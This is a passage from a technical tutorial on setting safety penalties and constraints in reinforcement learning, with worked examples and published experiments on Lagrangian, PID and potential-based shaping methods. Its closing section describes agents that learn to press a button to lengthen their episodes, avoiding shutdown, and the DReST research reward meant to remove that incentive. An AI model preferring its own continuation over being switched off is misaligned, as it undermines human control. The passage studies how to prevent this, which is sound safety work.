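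Both formulas use the average fall rate over many trips, so they can't be applied directly to the reward for a single trip. A single trip has either no fall or one, and max(0, 1 − 0.02) is 0.98, so the exact penalty would become a fixed penalty of 0.98β per fall, and the mixture would no longer be optimal. The algorithm has to estimate the average first. Wolf and colleagues estimate how often the policy visits each state and action, then derive a temporary reward from the current violation. Belouadah and colleagues add a quadratic correction to an adjustable multiplier. The correction vanishes when the policy meets the limit, so it doesn't change the solution of the constrained problem.

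### Penalties in recent experiments

A small penalty can be enough if the agent gives up little other reward by behaving safely. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter language model as a therapy chatbot in conversations with simulated patients. A second language model, the judge, rated each conversation on nine skills from cognitive behavioural therapy, with each score rescaled to between 0 and 1. The reward was the sum of the nine scores minus 0.1 for each of four safety failures: giving medical advice, failing to address a crisis, failing to address abuse, and failing to address a patient's difficulty in functioning.

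A penalty of 0.1 made a large difference. According to the judge, the average violation rate fell from 0.38 before training to 0.13 after it, while training without the penalty gave 0.43. The penalty had this effect even though one extra point on the original 0-to-6 scale of a single skill is worth 0.17, so a conversation that ignores a crisis can outscore one that doesn't. Such a small penalty was probably enough because asking about a crisis rarely conflicts with the nine skills. When there is no conflict, the difference in skill scores is close to zero, and so is the switching value.

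The chatbot was still unsafe after training. Two licensed practitioners rated 20 conversations per condition and found a violation rate of 0.20, with the model failing to address a crisis in 20 per cent of conversations. The judge also raised many false alarms. It caught 90 per cent of the violations in the categories with enough examples, but its F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.55. False alarms weaken a penalty because safe conversations incur it too. If the judge flags 90 per cent of unsafe conversations and 30 per cent of safe ones, a penalty of 0.1 lowers the average reward for unsafe conversations by only 0.06 more than for safe ones. The comparison between 0 and 0.1 shows that the penalty is needed, but not how small or large it can be and still work.

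A wider sweep needs a rule for when a penalty has become too heavy. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments, including navigation among hidden hazards and running under a hidden speed limit. Their agent adapts to a new task from its history of interaction, without further training. The multiplier λ is applied after training, not as part of a training reward. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−λ × predicted cost), with cost measured in standard deviations. If two actions start out equally likely and one has a predicted cost one standard deviation higher, the agent chooses the costlier action 27 per cent of the time at λ = 1 and less than 0.01 per cent at λ = 10.

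For each environment, Kwon and colleagues set the upper limit at the largest multiplier up to which the agent kept more than 75 per cent of the return it earned at λ = 0. This return counts only the task reward, so it measures task performance. Designers of training penalties can apply the same rule by measuring how much of the unpenalised agent's task performance the penalised agent keeps. But the limits Kwon and colleagues found don't apply to training penalties, because a multiplier that acts after training cannot prevent the agent from learning the task.

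Higher multipliers lowered the return and usually the share of episodes over the cost budget, but this share does not measure how far those episodes exceeded the budget. With a simulated four-legged robot, Kwon and colleagues let the multiplier vary between 0 and the upper limit and compared the result with λ = 0. The share of episodes over budget fell from 21.0 to 18.4 per cent, while the average excess cost per episode rose from 1.56 to 2.23. Episodes that broke the budget therefore exceeded it by about 12 on average, up from about 7. This may be because the agent predicts only the cost of the next step, so an action with a low immediate cost can lead to higher costs later. A sweep should report both how often episodes exceed the budget and by how much.

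### A procedure for setting a penalty

A designer who can use a simulator can estimate a reasonable penalty before running a full sweep.

1. **Estimate the lower switching value.** Train one agent without the penalty, and obtain one cautious policy that completes the task, such as a hand-written controller. Run both many times and record the return before the penalty and the rate of harm. Divide the difference in returns by the difference in harm rates. In the route example, 1,000 trips on each route would produce about 100 falls and 10 falls. The estimate would be close to 23, with a 95 per cent interval from about 17 to 33.

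2. **Estimate where refusal takes over.** Divide the cautious policy's return before the penalty by its rate of harm, assuming that refusing earns 0. The estimate is 490 here, but ten falls are few, and the true limit could be as low as 260. A beginner's limit is lower still, at 90 for an agent that falls on 5 per cent of its trips.

3. **Add a margin to the lower value.** Doubling the upper end of its interval gives a penalty of 66. This is nearly three times the true switching value, and it is still below the level at which the beginner would do better to refuse. Staying near the lower end also keeps the returns less noisy. If the margin pushes the penalty past the refusal estimate, the two policies are too similar in safety for a fixed penalty to separate them reliably, and the designer should change the reward or the task.

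4. **Train several agents and check for refusal.** Compare their completion and harm rates with those of an agent that does nothing. If the trained agents refuse, calculate the cautious policy's return with the penalty included. A negative return means that the reward itself favours refusal, so the penalty is too high. A positive return means that training has failed to find a better policy that exists. Starting from the cautious policy may then help more than changing the penalty.

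5. **Look for risky policies that the estimate missed.** If the trained agents cause more harm than the cautious policy, they may have found a shortcut that neither of the original policies used. Measure its return and harm rate, recalculate the switching value, and train again. Then test half and double the chosen penalty to see how close it is to either end of the working range.

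## Replacing the fixed penalty with a constraint

With a constraint, the designer decides how many falls are acceptable instead of how much reward to subtract for each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the penalty until the agent stays within that limit, though the algorithm has its own settings.

### From a budget to a penalty

The constrained problem is to maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d. Here J(π) is the expected return of policy π from the task reward alone, C(π) is its expected cost, and d is the cost budget. In the route example, C is the chance of a fall. If d is 2 per cent, the best policy takes the risky route on one trip in nine, for an average task return of 5.13. Once the agent is within the budget, reducing falls further earns it nothing, whereas a fixed penalty would reward every further reduction.

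Most methods turn the constraint back into a penalty through the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·(C(π) − d)

For any fixed λ, the term λ·d is a constant, so the best policy is the same as with an ordinary penalty of λ per unit of cost. The difference is that λ, the Lagrange multiplier, now changes during training. The algorithm looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and the λ that makes it as small as possible. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(C − d), so a step against the slope gives

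new λ = max(0, λ + η·(C − d))

where η is the multiplier's learning rate. The maximum stops λ from going negative, which would reward the agent for causing harm. When the agent exceeds the budget, λ rises, and when it is under the budget, λ falls.

Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 100, and the agent learns the best policy for the current λ before each update:

| Update | λ before | Best route | Fall rate | Excess over budget | λ after |
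|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | risky | 10% | 0.08 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | risky | 10% | 0.08 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | risky | 10% | 0.08 | 24 |

At 24, λ is above the switching value of 23.3, so the agent switches to the safe route. Its fall rate of 1 per cent is below the budget, so the next update lowers λ to 23. The agent then goes back to the risky route, and λ rises to 31. From then on, the agent spends eight updates on the safe route for every one on the risky route, and its average fall rate is exactly 2 per cent.

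No individual policy is right, even though their average is. If training stops at an unlucky moment, the designer gets an agent that falls on 10 per cent of its trips. A neural network that changes gradually may settle on a mixture of the two routes instead, but the update rule doesn't guarantee this.

### Why a budget is easier to set

A budget of 2 per cent means the same thing whatever the rewards are. If an engineer multiplies every reward by ten, the switching value rises from 23.3 to 233, so a fixed penalty of 50 no longer makes the agent safe. The budget needs no change because the multiplier rises further.

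The same is true when the robot moves to the second building, where falls are a tenth as likely. The risky route already meets the 2 per cent budget there, so λ drops to zero. If the company tightens that building's budget to 0.5 per cent, λ settles at around 323 without anyone having to calculate it.

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how much the best fixed weight varies between tasks. They trained a simulated robot on four navigation tasks, each with a cost limit of 25, using 25 fixed weights per task and 10 seeds per weight. The weight that just met the limit differed between tasks, and returns dropped at higher weights. The best weight mostly rose with task difficulty but dropped on the hardest task, so difficulty would not have been a reliable guide to choosing it.

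Spoor and colleagues also trained agents with an adjustable multiplier. On two tasks it matched the best fixed weight, and on the other two it earned a higher return, although training on one of those had not fully converged. They attribute the gain to the order of learning, since the multiplier started at 0.001 and the agent learned the task before being pushed back within the limit. Starting low keeps a heavy penalty from stopping an untrained agent from practising, but the agent breaks the limit early in training.

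A designer can still choose a bad budget. In the first building, the safe route has a 1 per cent chance of a fall, so the agent can meet a budget of 0.5 per cent only by refusing half its trips. The multiplier λ would rise to 490, where refusing a trip is as good as setting out. If the agent could not refuse, λ would rise forever. A λ that keeps rising therefore suggests that the budget is impossible to meet, or that the agent hasn't yet learned how to meet it.

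The meaning of the budget also depends on how the cost is defined. If the algorithm discounts costs at γ = 0.99, a steady cost of 0.025 per step counts as 2.5, even though it adds up to 25 over 1,000 steps. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) avoided this by applying the limit to undiscounted costs. Costs that combine several kinds of harm also need weights, which are effectively reward hyperparameters.

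### Where the sensitivity goes

The designer now has to choose the multiplier's learning rate and its starting value. In the route example, with λ starting at 0 and 1,000 trips between updates, the learning rate has these effects:

| Learning rate η | Updates before the agent first leaves the risky route | Falls by then | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 292 | 29,200 | λ stays close to 23.3 |
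| 100 | 3 | 300 | λ moves between 23 and 31 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | λ jumps to 800 and the agent refuses to set out |

In the last row, the agent refuses during two of every seven updates. Its long-run fall rate is still 2 per cent, but its average task return is only 3.8, compared with 5.13 for the best policy within the budget. Once training had settled, someone who checked only the average fall rate would see no difference between the three learning rates.

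The starting value matters most when the learning rate is low. If λ starts at 50, the agent takes the safe route from the beginning and avoids the early falls. If it starts at 600, the agent refuses every trip until λ drops to 490, which takes 55 updates at η = 100 and 5,500 at η = 1. A designer who has already estimated the switching value using the procedure for fixed penalties can start λ there. An error in the estimate matters less than it would with a fixed penalty, because λ will move.

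OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to a software library for safe reinforcement learning, also warns that users often have to set both values by hand. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward. Otherwise, it may violate the constraint.

Theory gives limited help in choosing the learning rate. Stooke and colleagues point out that convergence proofs assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, which implies that the agent may break the constraint many times before the penalty takes full effect. The update rule requires the excesses over the budget to add up to at least 23.3/η before λ can rise from 0 to 23.3, so a lower learning rate means more total harm during training.

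### Oscillation and PID control

The ordinary update adds up past excesses, so λ keeps rising while the cost is above the budget, even if the cost is already falling. λ peaks when the cost reaches the budget. The agent then becomes too cautious, λ slowly declines, and the cost rises past the budget again.

Engineers know this behaviour from control systems such as thermostats. Stooke and colleagues observed that the ordinary update is integral control, which responds only to the accumulated error. They added the other two parts of a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller:

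λ = max(0, K_P·(C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·D)

I is the running total of the excess, which cannot go below zero, and D is the increase in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. K_I corresponds to η in the ordinary update.

For example, suppose the budget is 25 and the cost falls from 40 to 30. With K_I = 0.01 and I starting at zero, the integral term rises from 0.15 to 0.20. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.05 gives a λ of 0.90 and then 0.45, so the penalty now falls with the cost. The derivative term can raise the penalty before the agent exceeds the budget. If the cost rises from 10 to 20, with I still at zero, the same K_P and K_D = 0.1, λ is 0.75 even though the agent is under the budget.

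Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. On one task with a four-legged robot, they varied K_I over a wide range. Without the proportional term, low values of K_I produced large swings in cost, and high values reduced the return because the multiplier kept jumping between extremes. With the term, most of the swings disappeared for K_I above 0.0001 and returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1, a roughly thousandfold working range. They did only four runs per setting. In all four environments where they repeated the sweep, the proportional term reduced total violations for K_I below 0.1.

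They also dealt with the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes the required λ ten times larger, so the starting value and all three gains would have to grow tenfold for training to proceed in the same way. Their solution is to multiply the cost's effect on each policy update by

size of the reward gradient ÷ size of the cost gradient

where a gradient is the direction and strength of the change that training would make to the policy's parameters. A λ of 1 then gives reward and cost equal influence, whatever their units. When Stooke and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10, the learning curves were nearly identical with this correction and very different without it. The correction cancels a change in the overall scale, but the designer still has to choose how the terms inside the reward compare with each other.

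### How PID control has held up

Later comparisons are less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a simulated car drives to goals, PID control lowered the average safety cost from 16.7 to 13.7 but raised the 99th percentile from 64 to 83.

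Spoor and colleagues compared the two updates on their four navigation tasks, with six seeds each. The table gives the share of time steps spent over the limit after the agent first reached it.

| Task | Ordinary update | PID update |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 47.3% | never reached the limit |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% |

They conclude that PID control moves the instability elsewhere and needs careful tuning. But they tested only one PID setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term, and it was a weak test of the method. Because the two gains were equal, the proportional term only counted the latest excess a second time, so it added little damping. The setting was also very slow: with a cost 25 above the limit, the integral term would take 400 updates to reach 1, whereas the ordinary update, with a learning rate of 0.035, would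 take two. The low gain may explain both the smoother multiplier and the failure on the Goal task. The experiment shows that PID control can fail with poor gains, so it can't be relied on to work without tuning, but it doesn't show how wide a range of gains works.

Recent papers still treat oscillation as unsolved. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) describes multiplier updates as often unstable in methods that learn from stored experience. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that both ordinary and PID updates oscillate and depend on their parameters. Their controller, which estimates disturbances and compensates for them, reduced violations by 74 per cent in the best case. Both papers are promoting a replacement for existing methods.

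### The CRAX sweeps

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) provide a broader comparison using *CRAX*, a set of eight simulated robot tasks, each with three levels of difficulty, that is fast enough for many long training runs. The cost limit is 25 per episode. Tomilin and colleagues varied one hyperparameter at a time on three of the tasks at the easiest level, with three seeds per value.

These are some of the results for PPO with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier on a task where the robot pushes a block to a goal:

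| Hyperparameter | Values tested | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier's learning rate | 3, 10, 30 | 32.1, 39.4, 23.7 | 25.2, 25.1, 24.9 |
| PPO clipping range | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 81.2, 74.7, 25.3 | 24.9, 25.1, 24.6 |
| Entropy weight | 0, 0.005, 0.02 | 4.7, 25.3, 70.1 | 24.6, 24.6, 25.0 |
| Policy's learning rate | 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001 | 10.1, 25.3, 51.4 | 24.7, 24.6, 25.1 |

The cost stayed within 0.4 of the limit throughout, so measuring only the cost would have missed that the reward varied by a factor of 17. Most of that variation came from the ordinary learning hyperparameters, which have nothing to do with safety. Reducing the clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 also raised the reward to over 80 for PID control and for P3O, a method that increases its penalty step by step while the agent is over the limit.

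FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can move the policy, was the least sensitive method. A tenfold change in the learning rate of its multiplier changed the reward on the pushing task by only about 5 per cent. Tomilin and colleagues say its reward was similar at every setting except one, but their results show somewhat more variation than that. On the same task, the reward fell from 71.2 to 36.0 when the weight that keeps the new policy close to the old one was raised from 0.5 to 5.

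PPOSauté, an implementation of the method in *Saute RL*, was the most sensitive. It adds the remaining budget to the agent's observations and includes a fixed penalty for exceeding the budget. Changing that penalty from −1 to −20 on the pushing task cut the cost from 48.4 to 4.5 but also lowered the reward from 16.6 to −26.4. The discount applied to the budget mattered just as much. At 0.95, the agent largely ignored the limit, with costs between 84 and 102 on the three tasks. At 0.999, it stayed within the limit, but its reward was negative on two of the tasks.

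Three seeds are too few to rank neighbouring values. PID control with its default settings scored 31.4 on the pushing task after 300 million steps in one sweep and 20.8 after 500 million in another, so differences of ten points may be noise. The sweep of the multiplier's learning rate covered only 3 to 30, with nothing below the default, and the multiplier always started at zero. The results therefore support a tenfold working range for the learning rate but don't show how the starting value affects performance.

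A separate comparison, with ten seeds on the easiest versions of the eight tasks, does support the original case for PID control. On every task where either method broke the limit during training, PID control broke it less than the ordinary update did.

### Correcting for a late multiplier

CSPO, from Belouadah and colleagues, attacks the delay in a different way. The quadratic correction that it adds to the multiplier depends on how quickly the cost responds to a change in the policy. The multiplier that acts on the policy is

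λ + α·(excess cost) ÷ (size of the cost gradient)²

and the second term applies only while the agent is over the budget. α is the share of the excess that the correction aims to remove in one update, between 0 and 1.

The division shortens the step when the cost falls steeply as the policy changes, because a short step is then enough to get back within the budget and a long one would reduce the cost more than necessary. The step has to be longer when the cost falls slowly. With an excess of 10 and α = 0.5, the correction is 1.25 when the gradient has size 2, and 0.05 when it has size 10.

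The correction works much like the proportional term in PID control, with a gain that the algorithm calculates. It vanishes as soon as the agent returns to the budget, whereas an accumulated multiplier would take many updates to come down. The designer still chooses α and the multiplier's starting value and learning rate, and the implementation also clips and smooths the estimated gradient. The correction does not scale with the reward, so if all rewards grow tenfold and nothing normalises them, it becomes ten times weaker relative to the reward.

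Belouadah and colleagues report that, on navigation and locomotion tasks, their method recovers from violations faster and earns higher returns within the constraint than other Lagrangian and penalty methods. They measured how long the agent took to become safe again, how much reward it kept while doing so, and how often it broke the limit. These measures are useful for any sweep of a multiplier's settings because the final cost does not show what happened earlier in the run. Their convergence proof covers the approximate problem that the algorithm solves at each stage, and it allows violations before convergence.

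### Shifting weight as the robot nears a limit

*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) drops the accumulated multiplier. Its method, ROGER, sets the weights directly from how close a robot is to its physical limits. The designer sets a threshold for each penalised quantity, such as how far the body tilts sideways. ROGER divides the estimated tilt by its threshold and squares the result to get the penalty's weight. The task reward gets the rest of a total weight of 1.

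Suppose the threshold is 0.2 radians for both sideways and forward tilt. At a sideways tilt of 0.1 and no forward tilt, the sideways penalty has a weight of 0.25 and the task reward a weight of 0.75. If the forward tilt then reaches 0.16, its penalty gets a weight of 0.64, which leaves 0.11 for the task reward. Once either tilt reaches the threshold, the task reward has no weight, so the robot learns only to straighten up. If the penalty weights add up to more than 1, ROGER scales them down to total 1.

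In simulation, a 60-kilogram four-legged robot trained with ROGER almost never exceeded its thresholds and earned up to 50 per cent more task reward than comparable methods. A physical four-legged robot learned to walk from scratch within an hour without falling. In the simulated comparison, a robot trained with a fixed penalty chosen by grid search was about as safe, exceeding the thresholds only about three times in 25,000 time steps. ROGER's advantages over a well-tuned fixed penalty are therefore that it earns more reward and doesn't need the search.

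Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong say that ROGER adds no hyperparameters that need tuning. The thresholds have a physical meaning, but the method also includes a safety margin of three standard deviations on each estimate, which the designer could change. The rule suits walking, where a good gait keeps the body level anyway. If the fastest gait tilted the body by 0.18 radians, within the threshold, the task reward would have a weight of only 0.19, and the robot would probably learn a slower gait. A Lagrangian method would let the robot tilt all the way to the threshold.

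### Ending the episode instead

Another way to avoid a penalty weight is to end the episode when the agent breaks a limit, so it loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. A robot that earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99 would lose about 100 in discounted future reward. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies this loss by ten, so the balance between task and safety doesn't change. The discount factor matters, though, because at γ = 0.9 the same robot would lose only about 10.

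Negative reward terms weaken this incentive. With an energy penalty of 0.8 per step, the robot's future reward is only 20, and it will take larger risks. With a penalty of 1.2, its future reward is −20, and breaking the limit becomes a way to avoid that loss. This can arise in Spider Lift, one of the CRAX tasks. The reward is forward speed plus a bonus for staying upright, minus half the squared norm of the action, and the episode ends if the robot loses its balance. The robot has 12 actuators, each limited to between −1 and 1, so the last term can reach −6 in a single step. Falling over can therefore raise or lower the robot's total reward, depending on the size of the bonus and how violently the robot moves.

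The designer can fix this by making every term non-negative. If energy use e lies between 0 and 1, the designer can replace −1.2·e with 1.2·(1 − e). Saving energy is worth as much as before, but the value of the robot's future can no longer be negative. A non-negative total would be enough, but if each term is non-negative, the total stays non-negative under any positive weights, so a later change to one weight can't reverse the safety incentive.

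The rule does not guarantee that the incentive is large enough. In the route example with P = 0, a fall already ends the trip and forfeits the goal reward of 10. The risky route is still best, because it saves 3 in step penalties and its extra falls reduce the return by only 0.9 on average. An agent that earns little early in training also forfeits little when an episode ends. If a task should finish quickly, positive rewards at every step can teach the agent to delay. A robot that earns 1 per step at γ = 0.99 will put off a delivery that ends the episode unless the delivery is worth about 100.

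### How much tuning remains

| Method | What the designer sets in the task's own units | What else needs choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | nothing | penalty weight |
| Lagrangian | cost budget | multiplier's learning rate and starting value |
| PID | cost budget | three gains |
| CSPO | cost budget | multiplier's learning rate and starting value, α |
| ROGER | a threshold for each quantity | safety margin on the estimates |
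| Termination | the violation that ends an episode | discount factor, size and sign of the reward terms |

Replacing a fixed penalty with a constraint changes what the settings affect, though it doesn't reduce their number, and PID control adds more. A fixed penalty weight determines which policy is optimal. With a constraint, the budget determines this, and the multiplier's learning rate and starting value affect only whether and how the algorithm finds that policy. In the terms used for rewards, a Lagrangian method has policy insensitivity to these two settings but not necessarily performance insensitivity.

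The CRAX results suggest that a constraint does save tuning when one configuration has to serve many tasks. PPO with a fixed cost weight of 1 met the limit in 12 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, and its failures were large, with costs from 34 to 418. The ordinary Lagrangian method met the limit in 23 and missed the other by 0.3. PID control met it in 19 and missed the other five by at most 1.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fixed weight, because Tomilin and colleagues did not tune it for each task, but a constraint is supposed to make that tuning unnecessary.

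An agent can meet the cost limit without making progress on the task. On the hardest version of Spider Lift, the Lagrangian agent had a cost of 1.4, which counted as safe, but a reward of 0.0. An adjustable multiplier can leave an agent inactive just as a heavy fixed penalty can, so a cost budget doesn't remove the need for a minimum score on the task metric.

A designer who adopts a Lagrangian method should therefore sweep the multiplier's learning rate and starting value over several powers of ten, as with a penalty weight, and record violations during training as well as the final cost. If early violations could hurt someone, the training should happen in a simulator. Spoor and colleagues suggest keeping the best policy found during training instead of the last one, which may come from a bad point in an oscillation. The designer should then test the chosen policy on new episodes, for the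 same reason that a penalty chosen in a sweep should be tested on fresh seeds.

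## Rewards whose best policy does not depend on the hyperparameter

The learning rate of a Lagrange multiplier affects training but not which policy is optimal. A few reward designs have a hyperparameter in the reward itself that provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged across all its allowed values. A bad value can still spoil training, and a small change to the reward can break the assumptions behind the proof.

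### Potential-based shaping

An agent that earns reward only at the goal may wander for a long time before finding it, so designers often add a bonus for progress. Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching the goal and a bonus b for each step that brings it closer, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. One step from the goal, it can finish and collect 10 + b. It can also step back and forth forever, which earns b on every second step and returns about 49.7b. Pacing returns more than finishing when b is above about 0.21, so raising the bonus from 0.1 to 0.3 changes the better choice from finishing to pacing.

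Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in shaping to rewards that lack a particular form, and proved that this form is safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot now pays for stepping back as well as earning for stepping forward. Its discounted shaping rewards over an episode are:

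- first step: γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step: γ²·Φ(s₂) − γ·Φ(s₁)
- third step: γ³·Φ(s₃) − γ²·Φ(s₂)

The positive term in each line cancels the negative term in the next. After T steps, the sum is

γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not change their ranking. Multiplying Φ by any constant k gives another potential, so the result holds at every scale. With a potential of −k times the distance to the goal, the robot one step from the goal gains k from shaping whether it finishes or paces. Finishing returns 10 + k and pacing returns k, so finishing is better for every k.

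Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The plain bonus did no harm below 0.21, but finding that limit required knowing the goal reward and the discount factor.

### Where the guarantee can fail

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the potential must be zero in every state that ends an episode. In the route example, suppose the potential rises from 0 at the start to 10 at the goal, and an agent that falls on the last step ends with a potential of 9. If the designer does not set these final values to zero, shaping adds 9.99 to the safe route's expected return, 9.9 to the risky route's and nothing to refusal. The safe route is then optimal for fall penalties from 22.3 to 1,489, instead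 of the original 23.3 to 490. At a penalty of 600, the agent sets out even though refusal is optimal under the original reward. The optimal policy now depends partly on the scale of the potential.

*EvIL* (2024) removes the leftover term differently. At the last step, the agent receives the potential of the starting state minus that of the final state, so without discounting the shaping rewards add up to zero. Part of the term remains in *STO-RL* (2026), where the potential depends on the time elapsed and the number of subgoals reached. With a limit of 100 steps, five subgoals and γ = 0.99, a successful episode of 20 steps ends with a shaping total of −0.033, and one of 50 steps ends with −0.061. The shaping therefore favours the shorter episode, which shows that a reward in the form of a potential difference can still affect which policy is best.

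The potential may change during training, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving its potential function as the agent learns. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews a method for converting any shaping reward into a potential that depends on the action as well as the state. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy. They proposed shrinking the shaping reward during training until it disappears. The agent then finishes training on the original reward, but the designer has to choose how quickly the shaping shrinks.

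The same cancellation makes potentials unsuitable for safety penalties. Suppose a designer gives the warehouse robot a potential of −5 whenever it is near a person. The robot loses reward when it enters the aisle and recovers it when it leaves, so the aisle is no less attractive than before. A penalty meant to change the robot's route has to change which policy is optimal, so it must not cancel out.

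### Why the scale still affects learning

Some algorithms keep a table of estimated action values and correct an entry each time the agent tries that action. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for these algorithms, adding a potential-based reward produces the same updates as starting the table with estimates that include the potential. The potential is therefore an initial guess, and its scale determines the size of that guess.

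For example, suppose an action's true value is 10, the potential in that state is also 10, and each visit moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the true value. The number of visits needed to get within 0.1 is:

| Scale k of the potential | Initial estimate | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 0 | 44 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 65 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 88 |

A good potential at the right scale leaves nothing to learn, but at ten times that scale it requires more learning than no potential at all. Real training is slower than this, because each estimate moves towards a target that depends on other wrong estimates. Scale matters even more when the potential is misleading. If a wall stands between the robot and the goal, a potential based on straight-line distance sends the robot towards the wall, and a larger scale means it takes more experience to correct the error.

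Changing the scale k of a potential-based shaping term does not change the best policy, but it may change how well the trained agent performs. If training time is limited, a designer still needs to sweep k, including k = 0 (no shaping).

Potential-based shaping still leaves the best policy unchanged when an entropy bonus is added. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) explains that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s). With an entropy bonus, action probabilities depend only on the differences between action values in the same state, so shaping does not change them.

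With GRPO, potential-based shaping may have no effect. All the answers in a group start from the same question, so if the algorithm scores whole answers without discounting and the final potential is zero, shaping adds the same constant to each answer's reward. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant.

### Potential differences from an unreliable judge

Potential differences can also make a reward easier to tune when there is no original task reward to preserve. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained agents with rewards derived from language models that often made mistakes. They showed a language model pairs of consecutive states and asked which was closer to completing the task, then used these rankings to train a model that gives each state a score σ(s). The usual method, which they call direct reward, uses the score of the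 agent's current state as the reward. Their method uses the change in score from one state to the next, σ(s′) − σ(s).

Rewarding the agent for the change in score between states reduces the effect of uncertain judgements. If the language model compares the same two states many times and picks one of them in a share c of its answers, training pushes the difference between their scores towards ln(c/(1 − c)). The difference is 2.2 when the model picks the same state 90 per cent of the time, 1.1 at 75 per cent, and zero at 50 per cent, so an agent gets no reward for moving between two states the model can't tell apart. Consistent mistakes still produce a large reward for the wrong move.

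Direct rewards often need a penalty for each step. Suppose a state beside the goal scores 1.5, the goal scores 2 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.99. An agent that waits beside the goal forever collects 1.5 per step, so it does better by waiting than by finishing unless the step penalty is about 1.5 or more. With potential differences, waiting earns nothing, so finishing is better at any step penalty, including zero. Lin and colleagues describe direct rewards as highly sensitive to such penalties and to other corrections, such as normalisation. They say potential differences ease the problem and let the designer replace the step penalty with ordinary discounting, which is far less sensitive.

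They trained PPO agents on three grid worlds with up to two locked doors and on three simulated robot tasks, with five seeds per method. Potential differences did better than direct rewards in most grid-world comparisons. But on the grid worlds with locked doors, the two weakest language models ranked only 54 to 65 per cent of pairs correctly, and every method that relied on a single ranking per pair from these models failed to learn the tasks. On the robot tasks, potential differences usually matched or slightly beat direct rewards, but did worse with some of the weaker models. The experiments support using potential differences to reduce tuning, provided the language model ranks pairs reasonably accurately.

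The theorem of Ng and colleagues does not cover this method, in which the leftover term is the whole objective. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the final state's score minus the first state's score, so the agent tries to end in a state that the judge scores highly. If Lin and colleagues had set the final potential to zero, every policy would have earned the same return. The method makes the reward less sensitive to a step penalty, but it does not ensure that the scores reflect what the designer wants.

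### DReST, a reward for indifference to shutdown

An agent that can earn more reward by running for longer has a reason to avoid being switched off. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose training agents to have no preference between running for a short time and a long time. By their definition, an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between the options at random. The trained agent should still do its job as well as possible in whatever time it has.

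The test environments are small grid worlds with coins. In one, an episode lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in the short episode and 3 in the long one. An agent trained with an ordinary reward for coins learns to press the button almost every time.

Their alternative is the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same grid world many times in a row. Each play is a run, and the series is a meta-episode. In run i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

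λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

The symbols have these meanings:

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1 (not a penalty weight here).
- N is the number of earlier runs in the meta-episode that had the same length as this one.
- k is the number of lengths the agent can choose between.
- m is the greatest total coin value available at the chosen length.

Dividing by m makes perfect play worth 1 at every length, before multiplying by the factor involving λ. In that factor, (i − 1)/k is the number of times the agent would have chosen each length so far if it had chosen them equally often. Suppose the agent chose the long version in three of its first four runs. In the fifth run, the exponent is 3 − 2 = 1 if it chooses the long version again and 1 − 2 = −1 if it chooses the short one. At λ = 0.9, the factor multiplies all rewards in the fifth run by 0.9 if the run is long and by about 1.11 if it is short.

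The agent can't observe which run it is in or what it did earlier, so it can't alternate and has to use the same probabilities in every run.

### The theorem and a two-run example

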